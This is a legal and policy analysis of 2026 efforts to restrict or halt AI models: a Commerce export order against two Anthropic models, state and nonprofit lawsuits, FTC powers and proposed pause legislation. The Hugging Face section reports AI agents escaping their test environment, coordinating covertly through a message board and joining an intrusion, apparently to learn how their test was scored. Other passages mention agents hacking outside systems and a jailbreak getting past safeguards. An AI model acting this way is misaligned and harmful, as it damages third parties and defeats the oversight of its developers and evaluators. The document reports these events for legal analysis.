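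Some people suspected that the order was aimed at Anthropic itself, because the Pentagon had already labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports this speculation, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. The Pentagon's label limits what the government and its contractors may buy, but the public can still use Claude. A court brief by Anthropic (2026) explains that the label rests on two statutes. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the designation under one statute was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech and that the company should have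 had a chance to respond first. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing military work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

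### How the models came back

Both sides wanted to resolve the matter quickly. Sacks wrote that "the Admin wants all of this to happen as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026), and Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, therefore came back first, which makes some sense because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the public.

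Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | The same organisations, while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government |

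Fable 5 returned with the new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the filter stops a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The filter also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

The return came with conditions. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

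Anthropic published a longer list of commitments:

- Government testers will get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- The company will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for official tests.
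- It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Several of these commitments have little to do with the jailbreak, and the promises about future models go well beyond the two models in the order, much as Nigeria's demands of Twitter went beyond the deleted post. Anthropic said some of the commitments continued nearly two years of work with the government, so it may not have given up much. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

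### How the letter became an order

American export controls rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS puts a product on a public list, and exporters look up the product and its destination to find out whether they need a licence.

BIS can bypass the list by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter, without public consultation. Just Security reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and that they often come before a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign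 national in the world.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with a "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A rule about diversion to a few countries is a weak basis for requiring a licence for a Canadian programmer, even though the government could defend the worldwide scope by arguing that a Chinese agency could easily open an account through a front company in Singapore. Lutnick's letter also did not explain what a military intelligence service would use the models for, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

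The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required, which helps Commerce's case. However, it applies to technologies the government has identified under an earlier part of the same section, through an interagency process that includes public comment. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power.

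Anthropic had strong reasons to obey first and argue later. In the letter, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". A wilful violation of the 2018 Act can bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Civil penalties don't require proof of intent. For each violation they can reach $300,000, a figure that rises with inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. If Commerce had counted each foreign user as one violation, then for just 10,000 users the maximum would have been at least:

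10,000 × $300,000 = $3 billion

The letter would also have been harder to challenge than most government decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires agencies to consult the public before making rules, and lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted actions under the export control statute from both provisions (50 U.S.C. 4821), so Anthropic could not have argued, as TikTok did in 2020, that Commerce had acted arbitrarily.

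The company could still have claimed that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The exemption covers functions exercised under the statute, so a challenger would say that it doesn't cover an order the statute doesn't authorise. Judges set a high bar for such claims, especially when the government invokes national security. But whether using a chatbot counts as an export is a question of what the statute means, which judges are less inclined to leave to officials.

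### Whether using a model is an export

The 2018 Act defines an export as either sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The second kind is known as a "deemed export". If a company in Texas shows a Chinese engineer the plans for controlled chipmaking equipment, the law treats that as exporting the plans to China.

Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

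The weights fit the law best, since sending a copy abroad looks like an ordinary export. A Biden administration rule briefly put the weights of advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, however, never left the servers Anthropic used. A control on weights would have affected some of the company's foreign employees but none of its customers. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might also have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

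The government could instead argue that it was controlling the models' answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the "development", "production" or "use" of a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable 5 explained to someone in Moscow how to build such software, the answer might well be an illegal export, and Anthropic would clearly have released it. This is the government's most promising theory, but it covers very few answers. A contract summary or a recipe, for example, isn't technology in this sense. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't mention answers or name any controlled item that the models would help someone build. To justify restricting the models entirely because of a few dangerous answers, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which would again depend on the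 disputed jailbreak.

That leaves access, which never shows a user the model's weights, code or design. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website. An agency can change its position, but it is hard on a business that has followed published advice for more than a decade to learn of the change from a letter that demands compliance the same evening.

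For foreign nationals inside the United States, the government's position is weaker still, because a deemed export requires a "release". In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, since it doesn't reveal anything. Giving a foreign national source code, the text that programmers write, can be a deemed export. Giving them object code, the version that a computer runs, is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes use it to reconstruct something close to the source. The Harvard essay argues that if the regulations allow that risk, it is hard to see why using a model, which reveals much less, should count as a release. The comparison applies only inside the country, because sending object code abroad can still be an export.

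Commerce's best reply is that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Someone who can do it has received something much more valuable than a few paragraphs of text. But a provider can watch for the unusual volume of prompts that distillation requires and cut off suspicious accounts. The German student in Boston isn't copying Fable 5 by asking it to check an essay. The possibility of distillation might justify limits on heavy users, or on customers linked to Chinese laboratories, but it doesn't make every conversation a release of the model.

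Anthropic might also have used the exception for published material in section 734.7 of the regulations, which covers information and software available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Fable 5 doesn't clearly qualify, because nobody outside the company could obtain a copy of the model. But if Commerce treats letting people use Fable 5 as releasing the model, then Anthropic had already released it to much of the world before the letter arrived. The exception would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

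A different law would not have been an easy substitute either. IEEPA covers services as well as goods, and American sanctions on Russia already include some cloud services. But the Berman Amendment, which protected TikTok, might also protect a model's answers.

Commerce would probably have lost on foreign nationals living in the United States and would have had a difficult case on users abroad. It could have strengthened its position by publishing a control on models that pass a defined test of hacking ability. Mayer Brown suggests using an existing temporary category on the control list, which would at least have let other developers know what worried the government. Publishing a control might have settled whether the models were controlled items, but Commerce would still have had to show that using a model remotely is an export.

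### The Remote Access Security Act

Many in Congress seem to think the law doesn't cover remote access. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce extend existing controls to remote use of an item if that use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), an announcement from McCormick's office, says the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access.

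The bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had this power, and Mayer Brown treats it as a sign that Commerce does not. This evidence is decent but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt, and a vote by one house in 2026 shows little about what both houses meant in 2018.

PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that the bill went to the Senate's banking committee. It was still pending when Commerce lifted the order. If the bill became law, it would largely settle the dispute over what counts as an export, but Commerce would still need to show that the model itself was an item subject to control and that foreign use of it posed a serious risk.

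### Twelve questions from Congress

On 18 June four members of Congress, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for a reply by 26 June. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, addressed some of the same points when he testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Other points became public through company statements and leaked letters.

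| Question | What has since become public |
|---|---|
| 1. Was this an "is informed" notice, and which laws did Commerce rely on? | Yes, and the letter cited the two provisions described above |
| 2. Did Commerce follow the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies, and if not, why not? | Kessler said there was no interagency review and that the law required none |
| 3. What facts showed an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use? | Lutnick named the risk in his letter without explaining the uses |
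| 4. Which technical tests supported the finding, and who carried them out? | Kessler pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 5. Do other models have the same capability, and did Commerce test them by the same standard? | Anthropic says that eight other models wrote the same exploit |
| 6. When and how did officials first raise their concerns? | A person close to Anthropic said that officials contacted it on 12 June |
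| 7. Did they first ask Anthropic to pause or fix the model, with the facts and time to respond? | Sacks says that Anthropic refused; Anthropic says that it got only verbal evidence |
| 8. What would lead Commerce to rescind the licence requirement? | Lutnick cited Anthropic's three promises when he lifted it |
| 9. What would lead it to restore public access, and when? | The same promises, on 30 June |
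| 10. What would Anthropic need to show to get a licence, and when? | Commerce removed the requirement instead |
| 11. Who decides whether to restore access? | Lutnick signed the letters |
| 12. Will other developers get such letters, or will there be a general rule? | Kessler said that BIS still had "tools at our disposal" |

Kessler's testimony, reported by S&P Global (2026), was most revealing on the second and fourth questions. When a company applies for an export licence, the departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application. Kessler said that BIS doesn't necessarily follow the same process for an "is informed" letter. So Commerce can impose a licence requirement by itself, but a company may need several departments to agree before it gets the licence. His answer may be right for the military-intelligence provision, but it is much less convincing for section 4817, under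 which emerging technologies are identified through an interagency process.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When she asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said that it was the job of another part of Commerce and cited CAISI. Commerce had treated the safeguards as an emergency, but according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved versions and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

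Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials increasingly make policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. That position is reasonable for someone who wants fewer rules, but a company that is regulated by one-off letters cannot know in advance what the government will object to.

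### The Legion lawsuit

A customer, rather than Anthropic, sued over the export order. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed a complaint in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would move ahead while its developers waited.

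Legion was a well-chosen plaintiff. As an American company, it could rely on the US Constitution, unlike its Canadian developers. It also had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government could have replied that Legion's American staff lost access only because Anthropic chose to close the models to everyone, but that reply would not have worked for the Canadians, whom the order covered directly.

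Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under both the 2018 Act and IEEPA, and that the models were informational materials. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Anthropic told reporters who asked about the case that it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership". The company was negotiating with the same officials at the time and had little reason to antagonize them.

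Legion dropped the suit after the models returned, although it could have argued that the dispute was still live because Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying that the case "was never just about Legion". She added that every company building on American AI faces the same threat until policymakers set clear rules.

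### What Commerce has done since

"Is informed" letters are private, so another AI company could receive one without the public finding out. Commerce may not need to send many if companies comply with less formal requests. On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said the government had requested this and called the arrangement a short-term step. The president's order of 2 June had made sharing models with the government before release voluntary. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know what BIS can do if they don't follow that path, which suggests that they are under some pressure to take part.

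Commerce issued a public rule on remote access in November, but it concerns chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around limits on chip exports.

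The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, so companies had little more warning than Anthropic did. But it has a firmer legal basis than the order against the Claude models. Chips are physically shipped across a border, so Commerce can attach conditions to the shipment without claiming that a customer who rents computing time has received an export. It cannot attach conditions in this way to a model like Fable 5, which foreign customers can use without Anthropic shipping them anything. The rule is also public and applies to every company in the same position.

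## Lawsuits asking courts to halt AI services

Howard Lutnick took Fable 5 offline with only a letter. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has no such power over OpenAI, so he has asked a judge for an injunction. He filed his request in public, OpenAI can answer with its own evidence, and either side can appeal the judge's decision. This process takes time, and Uthmeier was still waiting for a ruling more than six weeks after he asked for a temporary injunction.

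A judge can act faster by issuing a temporary restraining order, sometimes before hearing from the defendant, but the conditions are strict. An order published by the Vermont Judiciary cites the state's rule, which requires sworn facts showing that "immediate and irreparable injury" would occur before the other side can respond. The plaintiff in that case wanted to stop software updates that he said would end four "autonomous presences".

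### What a plaintiff has to show

The usual federal test for a temporary injunction comes from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about navy sonar and whales. The plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm before the case is decided, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Florida's courts use a similar test and also ask whether money could make up for the harm. California's judges mainly weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before trial.

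The test for an injunction is easier for a state to meet. Florida courts generally presume irreparable harm when the government sues to enforce a law that protects the public. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California's Supreme Court held that if a government will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, the judge instead compares the harm to each side. An AI company facing a ban on new models could probably show such harm.

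Private plaintiffs must usually also post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. California exempts public bodies from this requirement, and Florida judges can waive it for them. Florida puts OpenAI's value at over $850 billion, so a bond large enough to cover a long halt could be far more than a charity can afford.

### Florida's complaint

Florida Attorney General Uthmeier sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, four of them under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance, which the complaint defines as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health.

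In its complaint, Florida alleges that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, although the chatbot had given advice on murder, encouraged suicide and fostered addiction. The state also alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT and that OpenAI collects their data without their parents' consent. OpenAI told NPR that it had industry-leading protections for minors (*Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*).

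The state asked for civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so 100,000 violations could cost OpenAI $1 billion. It also asked for permanent orders against the deceptive practices, the collection of young children's data and the failure to warn users. It did not specifically ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models.

OpenAI moved the case to Judge Aileen Cannon's federal court. To justify the move, it cited the complaint's references to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida replied on 10 July that it was suing only under state law and had mentioned COPPA to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair. In September the federal court ruled that it had no jurisdiction and sent the case back to Highlands County, according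 to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The case spent at least two months in federal court, which did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

### What the September motion would stop

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that went well beyond his original complaint. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the requests, which would affect different groups of people.

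| What OpenAI would have to stop | Who would be affected |
|---|---|
| Developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails | Customers everywhere, since OpenAI does not train separate models for Florida |
| Letting minors use ChatGPT | Under-18s in Florida |
| Collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | Young children and their parents |
| Misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy | People deciding whether to use it |
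| Making ChatGPT seem human, for instance by using first-person language, and prolonging conversations to keep people engaged | All users, unless OpenAI made a separate version for Florida |

Adults could keep using ChatGPT, so granting the motion would not suspend the whole service. But for a 16-year-old in Miami, the effect would be much like that of Italy's 2023 order.

The motion's evidence came largely from OpenAI and its staff. The motion described cases in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, and quoted Paul Christiano, who had just joined the company's board, on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". It also cited an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI is "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand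 of man". OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026).

Florida's trade practices law is a weak basis for stopping new models because it covers advertising, offering and providing things of value, and a company that trains a model in private is not yet doing any of these. Public nuisance is the more plausible ground. Judges are also reluctant to grant a temporary order that goes further than the final order the plaintiff requests, although Florida could amend its complaint or argue that its request to end the nuisance covers new models.

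The wording of the request is also a problem. An injunction must state clearly what the defendant may not do, because disobeying it is contempt of court. The motion's phrase "third-party approved safety guardrails" would leave a judge to decide who the third party is and what it should test. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to make its data security reasonable, because the order set no enforceable standard. An order that named an evaluator and a set of tests would have a better chance.

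Days before the motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The company can therefore argue that no urgent order is needed. Florida can reply that OpenAI could resume training whenever it liked, which is roughly why the Supreme Court refused to dismiss Yonas Fikre's No Fly List case. The pause also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a court-ordered halt would ruin the company.

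The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), and no hearing date had been reported. The request to keep minors off ChatGPT is more closely related to the original complaint, so a judge could grant part of it and reject the halt to new models.

### California and the Hugging Face break-in

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating through a message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

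California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI's testing of the models was flawed and lacked proper oversight, Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and rejected blaming the machines. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

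The usual remedy for a public nuisance is abatement, an order to remove the danger or pay for its removal. A court could order OpenAI to better monitor and isolate the agents it tests, which would leave ChatGPT running. The case has barely begun. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint.

American courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to a company that sold opioid painkillers, and overturned a $465 million award. Bonta's case is a little easier in one respect, because OpenAI was still running the agents when they attacked, while the paint and drug makers no longer controlled what they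 had sold. But he must also show harm to the public, and Hugging Face is a single company, so the other incidents may matter as much as the attack.

### The nonprofits' suit

Four nonprofits filed the most ambitious case on 12 November, also in San Francisco, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

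The nonprofits want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems on their own. The companies could presumably keep their existing models online, so this too is mostly a request to stop future models.

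The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny lists the practices that they call unlawful:

- using AI systems to improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AI that matches humans at most tasks (artificial general intelligence) or far surpasses them (superintelligence)
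- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their own makers may be unable to contain

To show that a practice is "unlawful", a plaintiff normally has to identify another law that it breaks. This is fairly easy for hacking but much harder for developing superintelligence, which no statute in force in California forbids, so the nonprofits may have to rely on public nuisance or on the vaguer word "unfair". The complaint quotes the companies' executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". These quotes are good evidence that the companies know about the danger, but they do not make the research illegal.

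Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property. In 2023, California's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that an organisation can qualify if it diverted resources to counter a practice that threatened its existing mission. Groups that already worked on online safety might meet that test, but the cost of the lawsuit itself wouldn't count towards it.

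A judge may also decline such a case if deciding it would require the court to set complex economic policy. An order against five leading developers while Chinese and other American companies continued operating would raise that concern. No defendant had responded and no judge had ruled when Bot Mutiny reported on the case the next day.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division also face a lawsuit accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. Companies that pause together therefore risk being sued for collusion, while a company that paused under a court order would have a much better defence.

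### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, it can ask a federal judge for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" that law. The judge weighs the hardships and the agency's chance of winning, and the agency need not prove irreparable harm separately. If it gets a preliminary injunction, it normally must start its own proceedings within 20 days. The Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency can't use section 13(b) to recover money.

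The agency has also made companies delete AI models and other algorithms.

| Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceptive collection of Facebook users' data | Delete the data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition | Delete the models it had developed with their photos |
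| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collecting children's data without parental consent | Delete the data and algorithms built on it, and pay $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Delete the photos and algorithms, and stop using the technology for security for five years |

The last three were settlements, and Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not defend itself, so no company has tested in court whether the FTC can require deletion. The models were also much narrower than ChatGPT. If OpenAI had trained a model partly on children's chats without consent, deleting the whole model would take a service from hundreds of millions of people because of a tiny part of the model's training data. A judge might prefer to make OpenAI delete the chats and leave them out of its next model.

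The FTC's willingness to use these powers depends on who runs it. In December 2025 it set aside its order barring Rytr from selling an AI tool for writing customer reviews, because it considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation. In October 2026 it demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents on safety incidents. That demand could lead to a lawsuit, a settlement or no further action.

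### What OpenAI can argue

OpenAI has begun to set out its defences in separate cases over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It says chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. One victim's widow argues that the First Amendment can't protect the company's conduct. The judge who was "not prepared" to treat a chatbot's output as speech in the earlier case also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, rather than the ideas it expressed.

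The free speech defence is stronger against some of Florida's requests than others. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so the state can stop false safety claims if it proves them. Keeping minors off ChatGPT entirely is harder to justify. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and minors also use ChatGPT for schoolwork such as algebra. An order that stopped the chatbot from using the word "I" would regulate its wording directly. Training a model looks more like conduct than speech, so the request about training, though the broadest, may raise the weakest free speech objection.

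OpenAI can still argue that federal law overrides Florida's claims. The federal court rejected only "complete preemption", the idea that a federal law has taken over a subject so fully that a state claim belongs in federal court. COPPA bars states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with it, but in *Jones v. Google* (2023) a federal appeals court held that state claims enforcing the same duties are consistent. Another federal law, section 230, protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it fits a chatbot poorly because the chatbot composes its own answers. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law that would override state law, although some pending bills would.

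The most serious objection to Florida's halt on new models is that it would bind a company in San Francisco and affect users everywhere. Florida could cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the farms were in other states. But California's law restricted sales within California. By analogy, Florida could perhaps keep a new model from Floridians until someone had tested it, which is a much narrower restriction than stopping OpenAI from training it.

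An older case helps Florida more. In 1931, the Supreme Court ordered New York City to stop dumping rubbish at sea because it was washing up on New Jersey's beaches. The city objected that it was dumping outside the court's territory, but the justices said this did not matter because they had power over the city itself. But New Jersey had gone to a national court with authority over both sides, while Florida is asking one of its own judges to stop work in California. Florida would also need to connect that work to a danger within the state as convincingly as New Jersey connected the rubbish to its beaches.

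This is less of a problem for Bonta because OpenAI is based in San Francisco. If a California judge ordered the company to change how it tests models there, the order would govern work done in California, even though it would also affect users in Florida and Brazil.

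## Proposed laws for pausing or blocking AI models

Everyone who tried to stop an American AI model in 2026 had to rely on a law written for something else. Several proposals would create a specific power to stop AI models. They differ mainly on whether officials could stop a model first and defend the decision later, or would need a judge's approval first. Congress had passed none of them by early December. An executive order had taken effect, but it does not give anyone the power to block a model.

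### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's order lets developers show new models to the government before release. Officials had to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and officials had until 1 August to design the rest of the scheme. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

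The testing scheme in President Trump's executive order is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the clause doesn't stop officials from using powers they already have, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law against two Claude models. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that Anthropic should, in theory, have felt free to release Fable 5 without explicit approval, because the testing scheme did not exist yet. That seems right, and even a developer that joins the scheme now can't be sure that the government won't act against its model after launch.

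### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to LawAI, a research group on AI law, Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support it. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the draft proposed reporting duties, outside audits and civil penalties for developers of the most advanced models. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers.

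The draft led to a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover a model's development, its release or the developer's own use of it, so it could apply to a model with millions of users as well as an unreleased one.

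A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
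- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or a user

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster is years away, so "imminent" may exclude much less than most readers would expect.

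The secretary would have to put the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons for it. If the secretary had published relevant testing methods, officials would have to apply them first. The secretary would also have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but could ignore the advice. Each order would have to include a timeline for compliance, the conditions for lifting it and any fix that would remove the danger. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic included little of this.

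The secretary could issue a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary basis, and then a final one. Either would take effect as soon as the company received it. An order could lapse, or the secretary could rescind it. The bill also provides for setting aside, limiting or suspending an order.

### Anthropic's draft bill

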